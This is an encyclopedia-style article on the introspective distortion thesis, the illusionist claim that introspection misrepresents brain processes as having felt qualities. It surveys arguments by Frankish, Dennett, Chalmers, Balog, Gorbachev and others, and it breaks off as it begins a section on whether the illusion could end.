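# The introspective distortion thesis: the claim that introspection misrepresents brain processes as phenomenal

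## Phenomenal properties, introspection and illusionism

The introspective distortion thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of mind, that introspection misrepresents brain processes as having felt qualities. Someone who attends to a pain or a colour seems to find a quality, the hurt or the redness, that no description of the brain mentions. According to the thesis, no such quality exists, and people believe in it because of this misrepresentation. Gorbachev and Frankish (2025) named the thesis in *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, but it was already central to illusionism, the wider theory that experiences only appear to have felt qualities. Illusionists are a minority among philosophers, and Frankish (2016) concedes in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* that most people find the view incredible, even ludicrous.

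### Felt qualities and the hard problem

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) rejects these qualities in *Quining Qualia*, but he illustrates them with a glass of milk at sunset. A *quale* (plural *qualia*) is a way that something seems to you, such as how the milk looks at that moment, how it tastes when you drink it, or how it sounds as you swallow.

Pain is the other standard example. Someone who stubs a toe pulls the foot back, swears and limps, and a physiologist can trace the nerve signals that cause this behavior. But the toe also hurts, and that feeling seems to be something more than the signals and the behavior.

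A quale is also called a phenomenal property. People whose experiences have phenomenal properties are phenomenally conscious, and philosophers often say that there is "something it is like" to have such experiences. Frankish uses "experience" for the mental states that the senses directly produce, so his definition leaves open whether experiences have phenomenal properties. Seeing the milk, for example, is an experience whether or not it has a quale.

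Philosophers often describe phenomenal properties as simple, ineffable (no words can convey them to someone who has not had them), intrinsic (they belong to the experience itself, whatever its causes and effects), private to one person, and known immediately. This description conflicts with physical science, which studies things that have parts and effects and that more than one observer can check. U. T. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) illustrates the conflict with a person who reports a green after-image, the patch of colour that lingers after staring at something bright. Place points out that nothing in front of this person is green, and nothing in the brain is green either. If the report describes an object that is literally green, that object does not fit into a physical account of the world.

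David Chalmers, a philosopher who thinks phenomenal consciousness is real and not physical, gave this difficulty its usual name, the hard problem. He contrasts it with the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does, such as telling stimuli apart, combining information, controlling behaviour and reporting on its own states. He calls these easy because scientists know that the answer to each would be a mechanism that does the job. A neuroscientist might one day explain how the eye and brain pick out the pinkish light on the milk, how the drinker comes to call it pink, and how the hand finds the glass. The hard problem of why the milk looks like anything to the drinker at all would still remain.

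### Introspection and false representation

People come to believe in phenomenal properties through introspection, not by examining brains. Introspection here means whatever processes give people beliefs about their own current mental states. *Introspective Insecurity*, an essay on how far such beliefs deserve trust, defines it a little more narrowly, as an unmediated judgement about one's own current psychological state. Learning that I am in pain from a brain scan, or from noticing that I limp, would not count as introspection, which involves what at least seems to be direct contact with the pain.

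Illusionists think introspection is less direct than it seems. In their view, it works by representation, as perception does. A mental representation is a state of the mind or brain that presents something as being a certain way. Such a state can exist and still be wrong, just as a real road map can show a bridge that no longer exists.

Perception can go wrong in the same way. Place gives the example of a stationary light that appears to move. To explain why an observer reports movement, a physiologist need only show that the brain process behind the report is the kind that normally occurs when the observer watches something move. The physiologist does not need to find a moving light in the room or in the observer's head.

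A representation can even present something that could not exist. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three solid beams that seem to meet at right angles in a closed triangle, which is impossible in three-dimensional space. The psychologist Richard Gregory built an object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly one angle and like an ungainly construction from the others. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who compares sensations to impossible objects, calls it the Gregundrum. Frankish's *Not Disillusioned* (2016), a reply to commentators, uses the Gregundrum to show that a radically false representation can still be reliable. The best way to tell whether an object is a Gregundrum is to check whether it looks like an impossible triangle, even though it does not have that shape.

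If introspection works by representation, a person may represent an experience as having a phenomenal property that it lacks. Some realists deny that introspection works this way. Chalmers, for example, holds that people are directly acquainted with their phenomenal properties, through a relation that involves no representation and leaves no room for error. Much of the dispute over illusionism depends on whether introspection is representational.

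### Accepting the strange, taming it, or explaining it away

Frankish illustrates the options with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things with the mind alone. If someone appeared to have this power, scientists could accept that it is real and revise physics to make room for psychic forces. They could accept that it is real but argue that it depends on known forces, such as electromagnetism. Or they could conclude that it is not real and try to find out how the trick works.

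Phenomenal realists accept that phenomenal properties are real. Radical realists, including dualists, who take these properties to be non-physical, think that explaining them will take some major theoretical innovation. Conservative realists, who include most physicalists, expect to explain them in physical terms, with the resources of cognitive science or something close to it. Illusionists agree with the radicals that phenomenal properties would be deeply strange, agree with the conservatives that this is no reason to rewrite physics, and conclude that there are none. Katalin Balog, an opponent of illusionism, describes Frankish in *Illusionism's discontent* as offering it as "the least unpalatable of three rather defective positions".

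Illusionists thereby replace the hard problem of explaining how a brain produces felt qualities with the problem of explaining why experiences seem to have them, and why the impression is so powerful. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. It concerns judgements, reports and the mechanisms that produce them, so it is much closer to Chalmers's easy problems, which is a large part of its attraction. It remains unsolved, and Frankish admits in his reply to commentators that illusionists can at present offer only "vague sketches" of how the illusion might arise.

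### Strong and weak illusionism

Many conservative realists also think that introspection misleads us, but less badly. Weak illusionism is the view that phenomenal properties exist but lack some of the features they seem to have. A weak illusionist about pain says that the hurt is a real, physical property of the brain, and that we are wrong only in thinking it private or beyond description. Strong illusionism is the view that phenomenal properties do not exist but only seem to. On this view, introspection responds to some physical feature of the pain state, which Frankish calls quasi-phenomenal, and presents it as a felt quality. "Illusionism" on its own means the strong view.

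Frankish doubts that weak illusionism is stable, because it is unclear what remains of the felt quality without privacy, ineffability and intrinsicness. If what remains is whatever physical property makes people believe they have a felt quality, the strong illusionist agrees that this property exists but questions why it should be called phenomenal, since people's ability to fake psychokinesis does not make psychokinesis real.

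Others think the two sides are closer than this suggests. Christopher Devlin Brown and David Papineau compare illusionism with a posteriori physicalism, the view that phenomenal properties are physical although this cannot be deduced from the physical facts alone. According to *Illusionism and types of physicalism* (2024), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post on their paper, they conclude that the difference is a dispute over definitions. They may be right, but the distortion would remain. Strong and weak illusionists both hold that introspection misrepresents physical properties of experience, and they disagree about whether those properties should be called "phenomenal".

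### What illusionists do not deny

Illusionists do not deny that people see, hurt and care. According to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish checked in September 2025, he readily affirms that people have episodes of seeing, hearing and feeling pain, and that these matter to them immensely. He rejects one account of what such episodes are. In his example, I may be correct in judging that I see a red postbox, where red is a way that surfaces reflect light, but mistaken in judging that my experience has a reddish feel. Some philosophers have nevertheless taken illusionism to mean that nobody feels anything. Galen Strawson, for example, takes illusionists to deny the reality of conscious experience, and with it a major source of ethical value.

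Closer To Truth reports Frankish's view that pain is bad because it consists of highly aversive psychological states, which people are powerfully motivated to avoid, and not because it has an "intrinsic phenomenal nastiness". On this view, a person with toothache still has good reason to see a dentist.

Illusionists do not want people to stop talking about how things feel. Frankish imagines a theatregoer, Lucy, who says after *King Lear* that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. There was no real anguish on the stage, only an actor's words and gestures. But Lucy is talking about the fictional anguish they portrayed, which is what broke her heart, and no sensible person would correct her. He thinks everyday talk about the quality of experience works in a similar way, except that most people are like naive spectators who take the play for real life.

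A harder test for illusionism is the zombie, an imaginary creature that works exactly as a human being does but lacks phenomenal consciousness. Frankish accepts that, in this technical sense, illusionists are saying we are zombies. But philosophers usually present zombies as creatures with no inner life, and illusionists reject that description of us. They say that to have an inner life is to be aware of one's own states in a way that creates the impression of rich felt qualities, and that a zombie would have this too. Frankish grants that this is easy to say, but illusionists have to explain how it can be true, which is the illusion problem again.

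### From "mythological" properties to the distortion thesis

Related ideas are very old. Frankish credits Jay Garfield with showing that the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu already thought it a misconception to divide experience into a subjective and an objective side. In modern analytic philosophy, such ideas start with Place, who blamed the puzzle of the green after-image on what he called the phenomenological fallacy. This is the mistake of supposing that people who describe how things look are describing the literal properties of objects on a kind of internal cinema screen. Place argued that someone who calls the after-image green means only that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light. He called the phenomenal properties on the inner screen "mythological".

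J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended Place's thesis that sensations are brain processes against a list of objections. He too held that there is, in a sense, no such thing as an after-image, only the experience of having one. A person who reports an orange after-image is saying, roughly, that something is going on like what goes on when they really see an orange. The report leaves open what that something is, and Smart thought this was why nobody manages to pin any properties on "raw feels". He offered this analysis in reply to the objection that sensations have properties over and above those of brain processes. He called that objection the strongest he faced, and he was not sure that his reply succeeded.

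Neither Place's nor Smart's account requires introspection to distort anything. Place attributed the mistake to psychologists, physiologists and philosophers who misread ordinary reports. Smart held that people say too little about the nature of experience in these reports to be wrong about it. Illusionists go further and hold that the error arises in ordinary people, before any theorizing.

Dennett's 1988 paper "Quining Qualia" moved the argument in that direction. His joke verb "quine", from the name of the philosopher W. V. Quine, means to deny resolutely that something exists. Dennett granted that experiences have properties, but he denied that any of these have the special features that philosophers attribute to qualia. He wanted to put the burden of proof on readers who agree that other people hold extravagant views about qualia but feel sure that their own modest notion is harmless.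 Georges Rey, Derk Pereboom and Humphrey, among others, later developed similar positions under various names.

In 2016 Frankish gathered these positions under the name "illusionism". He rejected "eliminativism" because it suggests that belief in phenomenal properties is simply a theoretical error, and "irrealism" because illusions are real and can have considerable power. His article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* with commentaries from supporters and opponents. He wrote that introspection gives a partial and distorted view of experience and listed several ways illusionists might develop this claim, but he did not propose a detailed theory of how the illusion arises.

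The distortion got its own name later, when Gorbachev used a Russian version of the phrase in a 2024 conference paper. A joint article with Frankish followed in *Synthese* in 2025. On Gorbachev and Frankish's definition, the distortion thesis is the claim that the mechanisms of introspection misrepresent neural processes systematically, and that this distortion gives us a strong inclination to judge that the processes are phenomenal. Illusionists who accept this thesis must hold that the distortion exists and has this effect, but they need not accept any particular account of what it is. For instance, introspection might add a quality that is not there, or it might leave out so much that people draw the wrong conclusion from what remains. Gorbachev and Frankish find no consensus among illusionists about which of these or several other possibilities is correct, and they note that few have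 explored the options.

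## The distortion thesis step by step, and the arguments for it

Suppose someone looks at a ripe tomato, attends to how it looks, and judges "my experience has a reddish feel". If the distortion thesis is true, a chain of physical events leads from the tomato to this judgement, nothing in the chain has a reddish feel, and the judgement is false. Illusionists agree on the outline of the chain and on a few things it must not contain, but they disagree about most of the other details.

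### From the tomato to the judgement

Light from the tomato reaches the eye, and the visual system enters a state that represents something red and round. Frankish assumes that sensory states like this are analogue representations, whose features vary with what they represent, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. The state would represent how intense the red is, where the tomato is relative to the viewer, and where the colour falls in a space of possible colours, near orange and far from green. Most realists could accept all of this. Illusionists can disagree about what else the state represents and how it depends on attention.

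Some of the state's physical properties, which Frankish calls quasi-phenomenal, then set off the illusion. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically triggers introspective representations of phenomenal redness. It may be "complex, gerrymandered", because it is defined only by its effect on introspection. Similarly, smoke, steam and dust can all set off a smoke alarm, and "whatever sets off this alarm" is a real physical property even though they have little else in common.

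Illusionists must say that some such property exists and that it is not "feely", but they need not say which property it is. It might belong to the content of the sensory state or to its neural vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. The viewer's reactions to the red might also contribute. According to Closer To Truth, Frankish prefers an account in terms of reactions. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with a critic named Clark, he holds that the real character of experiences consists in complex patterns of reactions, and that introspection leads us to mistake these patterns for simple qualities.

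An introspective process has to detect the quasi-phenomenal property. Illusionists must say that this process works by representation, and that the representations it produces are not themselves phenomenally conscious, since otherwise the theory would explain an illusory feel by means of a real one. Illusionists also reject the idea of an inner spectator. Here Frankish follows Dennett, who holds that once the brain has registered something, no further part of it has to look at the result. Instead, many unintelligent subsystems share the work of reacting to it. This leaves open how the brain detects the property. It might monitor its sensory states all the time, or only when the viewer attends to them. It might also have no dedicated monitor, and the sensory state might simply influence the systems that control thought and speech.

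Illusionists also disagree about what introspection produces. Some say that it leads directly to a disposition to judge, so that the viewer is ready to think and say that her experience has a reddish feel without any inner picture behind this readiness. Others say that introspection first produces a representation, something like a perception, which presents the sensory state as reddish. The judgement then rests on that representation, much as the judgement that a stick in water is bent rests on how the stick looks. Frankish allows for both versions, but in the exchange with Clark he explains our sense that experiences have an indefinable character by saying that we are "disposed to think and say that they do".

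Illusionists who posit only a disposition to judge have to explain why the redness seems so vivid, since a readiness to judge might feel like a hunch. Those who posit a quasi-perceptual stage have to explain how a state can present a felt quality without having one.

Both groups also need to explain how anything in the brain could represent a quality that nothing has. Balog thinks they cannot. People can form the concept of a unicorn by combining concepts of real things, but she holds that the concept of a reddish feel is too simple and direct to be formed that way. She concludes that either it would take a miracle for introspection to represent all these non-existent qualities, or our introspective concepts refer to nothing and are "mental junk".

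Frankish suggests two ways out. The first is that the content of a phenomenal concept might depend on its role in the mind, including its links to other concepts, sensory states and behaviour. Balog calls this "little more than hand-waving". The second is that phenomenal concepts might be hybrids, combining a general notion of a simple, intrinsic, immediately known property of experience with an ability to recognize particular sensory states when they occur. The concept of a reddish feel would then be the concept of *this* kind of phenomenal property, and it would fail to refer, as "that kind of ectoplasm" does when a credulous guest says it at a séance. The hybrid proposal answers part of Balog's objection, since a hybrid concept is not simple. But a realist could still ask whether "simple, intrinsic and immediately known" describes anything as specific as a feel.

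The last step is the judgement. In the definition from *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, the distortion strongly *inclines* us to make this judgement, so we can resist making it. Frankish compares the case to a visual illusion. Someone who becomes an illusionist still introspects as before and still feels the pull of the old judgement, although Frankish thinks that meditation or hypnotic suggestion may weaken that pull. He also mentions a variant, which he credits to the philosopher Richard Hall, on which vision presents the tomato itself as having a phenomenal colour in addition to its real physical one. He thinks the two versions differ mainly over where the illusory quality seems to be.

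### The meta-problem and the problem intuitions

The viewer may go on to make further judgements, for instance that no study of her brain could explain the reddish feel. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, sets out to explain judgements of this sort. The meta-problem is the problem of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. He calls our dispositions to make the relevant judgements and reports "problem intuitions", and he takes four classes to be central:

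- Explanatory intuitions: consciousness is hard to explain, and an account of what the brain does would not explain it.
- Metaphysical intuitions: consciousness is non-physical, or somehow simple and fundamental.
- Knowledge intuitions: people know their own experience in a special way, and can hardly know what it is like to be a bat.
- Modal intuitions, about what is possible: a physical duplicate of a person might lack consciousness, or one person might experience red where another experiences green.

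Around these he places several related intuitions, such as that consciousness makes life worth living and that robots do not have it.

Chalmers asks for an explanation in "topic-neutral" terms, meaning one that does not mention consciousness or anything equivalent to it. Such an explanation might describe neural or computational mechanisms, so the meta-problem counts as one of the easy problems, though nobody has solved it. Frankish's illusion problem is the meta-problem with the added assumption that consciousness is an illusion. Chalmers does not make that assumption, but he thinks illusionism deserves more attention and writes that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

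He argues that the distortion thesis needs more than the claim that the brain has a model of its own states. People also represent their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and this does not leave them with an acute sense of mystery. So an illusionist has to find something about the introspection of *sensory* states that produces the illusion.

The other constraint is how many people have the intuitions. The distortion thesis is defined as a claim about "us", but Chalmers points out that there is little research on the core problem intuitions outside philosophy. One study he cites, by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, found that people judge phenomena tied to subjective experience to be relatively hard for science to explain. Among professional philosophers, a survey found 56% in favour of physicalism about the mind and 27% against it, and 16% judged that zombies are not conceivable.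 Some of the dissenters may have the intuition and override it. Chalmers expects the intuitions to have both near-universal causes, such as introspective mechanisms, and variable ones, such as culture and language. For the distortion thesis to hold, introspective mechanisms must be a major cause of the intuitions. If the intuitions came mostly from books, Place's diagnosis that theorists misread ordinary reports would be nearer the truth.

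### Physicalists who blame introspection for less

Many physicalists agree with illusionists that the puzzle starts with introspection, but they think the reddish feel is real. Weak illusionists think introspection wrongly presents the feel as private, intrinsic or ineffable. Other physicalists trace the puzzle to the way we think about the feel, without claiming that introspection is wrong about it.

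That idea is known as the phenomenal concept strategy, which the philosopher Brian Loar first developed. Balog defends a version on which a person who attends to her experience forms a concept that contains the experience. If I attend to a feeling of excitement, that feeling is part of my thought about it, and this is partly why the thought refers to it. I therefore grasp what the feeling is like directly, without any information about its causes or effects. I learn about the brain in a different way and through different concepts, so what I learn never seems to explain the feeling. By contrast, facts about H2O molecules do explain why water is transparent and drinkable. According to Balog, we would find consciousness puzzling in this way even if the feeling and the concept were both brain states, as she believes they are.

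Frankish objects that these concepts must still be concepts of a *feel*. If introspection picked out a bare "something", nobody would resist the idea that this something is physical. If it picks out a feel, the physicalist still has to explain how a feel can be physical. Chalmers makes a similar complaint about several versions of the strategy. We also have concepts for recognizing a certain kind of cactus, but cacti do not seem mysterious the way experiences do.

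Chalmers also puts the objection as a dilemma about whatever special feature the strategy gives to phenomenal concepts. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person who lacks the feature, then physics does not explain it. If we cannot, then zombies would have it too, and it does not explain how our situation differs from theirs. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, replies that the feature can be described in two ways. Described physically, it follows from the physical facts but does not explain our puzzlement. Described as the presence of a feeling in a thought, it explains the puzzlement, but nobody can derive it from physics. She thinks this is a problem only if one already assumes that whatever is conceivable is possible, which is the assumption in dispute, and she acknowledges that the result is a stalemate.

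Not all physicalist realists agree with her. David Papineau, in his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), calls the conceptual gap between physical and phenomenal facts "a highly implausible account" of the problem intuitions.

Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, is more optimistic about introspection. He thinks it already gives us access to brain states, but only coarsely, because we learn to describe our inner lives in a crude everyday vocabulary. A child who hears a symphony as a single seamless voice can, forty years later as a conductor, hear its separate chords and melodic lines. Churchland suggests that people who had mastered a completed neuroscience might similarly learn to notice dopamine levels or the firing rates of particular pathways through introspection.

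Churchland's test case is Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary neuroscientist, who knows everything about the brain but has lived in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that she would learn something new on first seeing red, and that physical knowledge must therefore leave something out. Churchland answers that when she first sees red, she might identify her state by introspection as "a spiking frequency of 90 hz: the kind a tomato would cause". Skilled musicians can do something comparable when they pick out a chord they have never heard, knowing only its name. He adds that colour sensations may be something like chords, since one theory of colour vision holds that they depend on three separate values.

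To an untrained ear, a chord seems to be an undivided whole. Churchland would say that the listener has not yet noticed its structure. An illusionist about the reddish feel makes the stronger claim that introspection misrepresents a complex physical state as a simple quality. Churchland expects that training with new concepts could transform introspection, while Frankish compares the illusion to visual illusions that persist after we know the trick. Churchland's training would need a finished neuroscience, which nobody has.

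### Whether weak illusionism collapses

Frankish first made his case against halfway positions in an article about "diet qualia", his name for the watered-down felt qualities that weak illusionists accept. Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, concludes that the diet notion has no distinctive content. Together with his later work, the argument runs:

1. If phenomenal properties are real, they must be something more than quasi-phenomenal properties, which merely cause us to believe in a feel.
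2. Weak illusionists say that phenomenal properties are not private, intrinsic or ineffable.
3. Without those features, nothing remains that would make a property more than quasi-phenomenal.
4. So weak illusionists have no phenomenal properties left to be realists about.

Frankish supports his claim by looking at how physicalist theories work in practice. On the higher-order perception theory, for example, an experience has a feel when the mind perceives the neural state that carries it. He grants that creatures built this way might well come to think that their experiences had an intrinsic quality. But the theory would then have explained why they think so, which is what illusionists set out to do.

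Some of Frankish's opponents agree with him about the halfway positions. Tartaglia rejects physicalism in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* but endorses the claim that if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion. Chalmers, for a different reason, thinks only strong illusionism could dissolve the hard problem. In his view, the problem never depended on privacy or intrinsicness, because someone who doubts that the reddish feel is private can still ask why there is anything it is like to see a tomato. He still thinks some version of weak illusionism is almost certainly true, for instance because people wrongly think their visual experience is detailed right to the edges.

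Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, offers a realist answer. He agrees that realists should not build privacy or the other suspect features into their notion of phenomenal consciousness. He defines it by example rather than by description, as one might explain "furniture" by pointing to tables and chairs but not sinks. His positive examples include the sight of a page, a tune in the head, sudden fear on the road and the events of a dream. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fat in the gut and a picture flashed too briefly for anyone to see. He takes phenomenal consciousness to be the most obvious thing that the positive cases share and the negative ones lack, "the thing that kind of smacks you in the face".

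Schwitzgebel's definition by example gives realists a notion of phenomenal consciousness that is not trivially functional and does not commit them to anything non-physical. But he has to assume that the obvious category the examples pick out is not empty, which he admits is a substantive commitment. He also rules out the reading on which the examples share only a disposition to judge that one is having wonderful experiences. An illusionist will reply that if introspection misrepresents all the positive examples in the same way, they will seem to share an obvious feature that none of them has. I think the definition answers the charge that realists cannot say what they mean, but leaves open whether anything fits it.

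### The debunking argument

The collapse argument is aimed at physicalists who want to keep a real feel. Illusionists also offer direct reasons for thinking that there is none. One of them starts from how we come to believe in it. If someone could fully explain people's reports of UFOs without any spacecraft, that would be a reason to discount the reports. Frankish applies the same reasoning to a non-physical consciousness, since zombies would have no such consciousness and would talk about it exactly as we do. Chalmers, who does not accept the argument, puts it in a general form:

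1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness itself.
2. Beliefs about consciousness that can be explained in this way are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

An unjustified belief can still be true, so reaching illusionism takes a further step, which Chalmers considers natural. He challenges the premises instead. He holds that consciousness is part of what makes up our beliefs about it, so no full explanation of those beliefs could leave consciousness out. He also thinks that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that this justifies our beliefs about them whatever their causes.

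In a third reply, which does not rely on his own theory of consciousness, Chalmers points out that "independent" can mean several things. A physicist could explain why I believe there is a table in front of me by describing only particles, without using the word "table". My belief would still be justified, because those particles make up the table. The argument works only if consciousness plays no role in causing our beliefs and is neither a part nor a product of the processes that cause them. A topic-neutral solution to the meta-problem would not establish that.

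Balog makes the same point on behalf of physicalists. If the reddish feel is a neural state, a purely neural account of our beliefs may well mention the feel under its neural name. She also doubts that a topic-neutral explanation will work. She imagines yogis who can pick out some of their own brain states directly, by being in them, without knowing what these states are. Their concepts seem to match our phenomenal concepts when both are described in topic-neutral terms, but the yogis find nothing mysterious about the states. So whatever the two kinds of concept have in common cannot explain our problem intuitions.

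The yogi example is a good objection to explanations that appeal only to a direct but uninformative way of picking out brain states, but it is a weaker objection to the distortion thesis. The yogis learn nothing about the nature of their states through introspection, whereas illusionists hold that our introspection represents our states falsely. That difference might explain why we are puzzled and the yogis are not, provided that illusionists can describe the false content without referring to real feels, which Balog doubts.

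Chalmers admits to some discomfort even if his replies succeed. If the structure of the brain's processes explains almost everything about why we say we are conscious, and that structure could exist without consciousness, then it looks like luck that what we say is true. He thinks the most promising response is to hold that consciousness itself plays the causal role in those processes, but he concedes that nobody has shown how it could. The worry is milder for physicalists who identify consciousness with a brain state, because on their view the processes could not occur without consciousness.

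The first premise also depends on future work, since no detailed explanation of our beliefs about consciousness exists yet. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, suspects that even good work on the meta-problem would not settle much. Each of the main positions on the hard problem can offer its own account of why people report a problem, and he argues that we have no way of deciding which is correct.

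### The argument from anomaly

Frankish has another argument that does not wait for a finished explanation of our beliefs:

1. If a property resists physical explanation, or if people can detect it only from one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory.
2. Phenomenal properties resist physical explanation, and only the person who has the experience can detect them.
3. It is possible that we are mistaken about them.
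4. So they are probably illusory.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and he backs it with a general preference for modest theories. He holds that scientists should not make radical changes if small ones will do, especially when the pressure for change comes from a source as parochial as human introspection. On this view, the considerations dualists cite, such as the conceivability of zombies, support illusionism at least as much as dualism.

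Balog replies that illusionists have borrowed from dualists the assumption that whatever is conceivable is possible. Dualists argue that zombies are conceivable and therefore possible, so physicalism is false if anyone is conscious. Illusionists who use the same reasoning keep physicalism and deny that anyone is conscious. Balog accepts both physicalism and consciousness, and rejects the assumption. She finds it odd that people who are willing to doubt their own pains do not first doubt a disputed principle about possibility. If her account of phenomenal concepts is right, we should expect a real, physical feel to resist explanation, so the difficulty of explaining it is not evidence that it is illusory.

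Balog's further objection starts from Frankish's claim that if we knew everything about our sensory states, their effects and our introspective access to them, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had all of this and no inner life. If such zombies are inconceivable, she argues, we lose the main evidence that phenomenal properties are anomalous, and with it the reason to deny them. Chalmers's account suggests that an illusionist should answer that there seems to be a gap between physical and phenomenal truths, and that this appearance is part of the illusion. This answer is consistent, but it weakens the illusionist's argument. If only the appearance of a gap counts as evidence, Balog can explain the appearance too, without denying that experiences have a phenomenal feel. The choice then depends on which explanation is better, and each is still only a sketch.

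### The argument that introspection cannot check itself

The argument from anomaly includes the claim that we might be mistaken about phenomenal properties. Many people would reject it at once, so Frankish defends it separately:

1. Phenomenal properties can affect what we think, say or do only if the mind represents them.
2. A representation can be false.
3. We have no introspective way of checking whether our introspective representations are true.
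4. So, for all we know, our representations of phenomenal properties are false.

He supports the claim about representation with a thought experiment about a creature that has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them. The creature could not report, remember or care about its feels. Any feel that matters to a person's mental life must therefore be introspectively represented, even if the feel is non-physical. The claim about checking draws on Pereboom. Someone who doubts the tomato's colour can carry it to the window, ask a friend or use an instrument, but they cannot check the reddish feel from a second vantage point within introspection.

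Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that error is possible. If we cannot check introspection from inside, we cannot detect its errors from inside. Frankish adds that, to the extent that we can check from outside by examining the brain, we do not find the felt qualities. That would be positive evidence of error, but physicalist realists can reply with Churchland's point that we can know one thing under two descriptions without realizing that both describe the same thing. John may know that aspirin relieves pain without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid does, although they are the same substance. A neuroscientist who examines the viewer's brain might likewise be looking at the reddish feel without recognizing it.

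Balog objects mainly to the claim that introspection represents a feel in a way that could be false, since on her view the thought contains the feeling it is about. She also warns that doubt about introspection may extend to our thoughts. If I could not be sure what I am thinking now, I could not rely on any reasoning, including the reasoning behind illusionism. Illusionists can limit their doubt to phenomenal properties, but she thinks they must then explain why introspection can be trusted about thoughts and not about feels. She compares illusionism to scepticism about the external world, which also fits the data but which hardly anyone accepts for that reason.

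Chalmers answers the whole case with a shorter argument: people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism is true, nobody does, so strong illusionism is false. He models it on G. E. Moore, who held up his hands to prove that there is an external world. Chalmers knows that illusionists predict he will find their view unbelievable. He replies that his evidence is the fact that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious.

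Loginov (2024), in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, describes a counter-argument by the illusionist François Kammerer, who holds that common sense may defeat a philosophical argument but not a scientific one. Physicists, for example, gave up absolute simultaneity even though it was common sense. Kammerer thinks the case for illusionism is partly scientific. Loginov doubts that it is scientific in the same sense, because Einstein made specific predictions that others later confirmed and illusionists have nothing comparable. He still thinks Chalmers's argument fails, because in his view belief in phenomenal consciousness is not part of common sense. Illusionists should be wary of that defence, because if ordinary people do not believe in phenomenal properties, it is harder to maintain that introspection strongly inclines them to.

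## How the possible distortions are classified

Illusionists who accept the distortion thesis still have to say what introspection gets wrong. In *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, Gorbachev and Frankish preliminarily classify the possible answers along three dimensions, which they call positiveness, conceptuality and dispellability. Each dimension has two options, so there are eight possible patterns of distortion, each a different hypothesis about how the illusion arises. Gorbachev and Frankish assess the plausibility of these patterns only tentatively and do not argue for any one of them. They aim to map the options and encourage experiments.

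### Adding a feel or leaving out the mechanism

Positiveness concerns whether introspection adds something or leaves something out. In a 2024 conference paper, Gorbachev called a distortion positive if introspection represents phenomenal consciousness that is not there, and negative if introspection simplifies. Similarly, a map that shows a nonexistent bridge is false, while a map that leaves out contour lines may be accurate in everything it shows, though a careless hiker may still conclude from it that the ground is flat.

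Pereboom hypothesizes a positive distortion, in which introspection presents experiences as having a qualitative nature they lack. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano describes a negative one. He thinks the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention that leaves out the neural machinery.

On both accounts the person makes the same false judgement that the experience has a feel. This judgement is harder to explain if the distortion is negative. Missing contour lines explain why the hiker thinks the ground is flat, but not why she would believe in a bridge. Similarly, missing detail could explain why an experience seems simple, but a simple thing need not seem to have a felt quality. A theory on which introspection only leaves things out therefore needs a further step to explain why the experience seems to have one.

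### Faulty data or faulty interpretation

Conceptuality concerns where the error occurs. Introspection might deliver false information, or people might misinterpret information that is not false. Gorbachev (2024) points out in *Consciousness and illusion* that illusionists usually describe the first kind of error, but many of their examples fit the second better.

One of Gorbachev's examples is the Gregundrum, an object that looks like an impossible triangle from one angle. A viewer who takes it for a real Penrose triangle or a flat picture is mistaken, while a viewer who knows about Gregundrums is not, although they all see the same thing. He concludes that the error lies in how viewers interpret what they see.

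He finds the same idea in several illusionists. Dennett wrote that the hard problem arises because people *think* there is something it is like to be them, and that dogs have no such problem even if there is something it is like to be a dog. Garfield holds that people respond to sensory information with concepts and mistake this response for direct awareness of their experience. In *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Shabasson (2021) traces the illusion to unconscious inferences about sensory states.

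Gorbachev also asks illusionists to imagine someone who has the same introspective data as everyone else but has never believed in phenomenal properties. If this person is free of the illusion, the illusion depends on interpretation. If he still has the illusion, illusionists must tell someone who agrees with them that he is wrong about how things seem to him. Illusionists can accept this second option more easily than Gorbachev suggests, since people can see two lines as unequal without believing that they are. But someone who sees the lines that way will normally say so when asked. If the imagined person sincerely reported no inclination to believe in phenomenal properties, it would be hard to insist that he had the illusion.

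Gorbachev thinks an error of interpretation poses little threat to realists. People must be interpreting something, and realists will say it is phenomenal consciousness. They can even accept weak illusionism, the view that people misinterpret phenomenal consciousness as private or impossible to describe. He thinks an error already present in the data is a more serious threat, because changing one's interpretation would not remove it.

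But an illusionist can accept the error of interpretation and still deny that there is any feel. Someone who mistakes a shadow for a burglar has misinterpreted something real, but it isn't any kind of burglar. Likewise, people might be misinterpreting a sensory state that has no felt quality. The illusionist would then need to explain why people everywhere make this particular mistake.

It is also hard to say where introspection stops and interpretation begins. According to Gorbachev, Kammerer thinks that introspection itself applies a basic, naive theory of the mind, in which case its output is already an interpretation. Frankish, in his reply to Garfield, accepts that the illusion may be only a mistaken belief, but thinks the brain might also have sensory systems that target its own activity and give the illusion a "quasi-perceptual element". Gorbachev also allows that people might misinterpret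 data that are already false, and a theory of this kind would combine two of the eight patterns.

### Whether the illusion could end

Dispellability concerns whether anything could remove the illusion. This would require removing the pull of the judgement that experience is phenomenal, which illusionists still feel even after they reject it.

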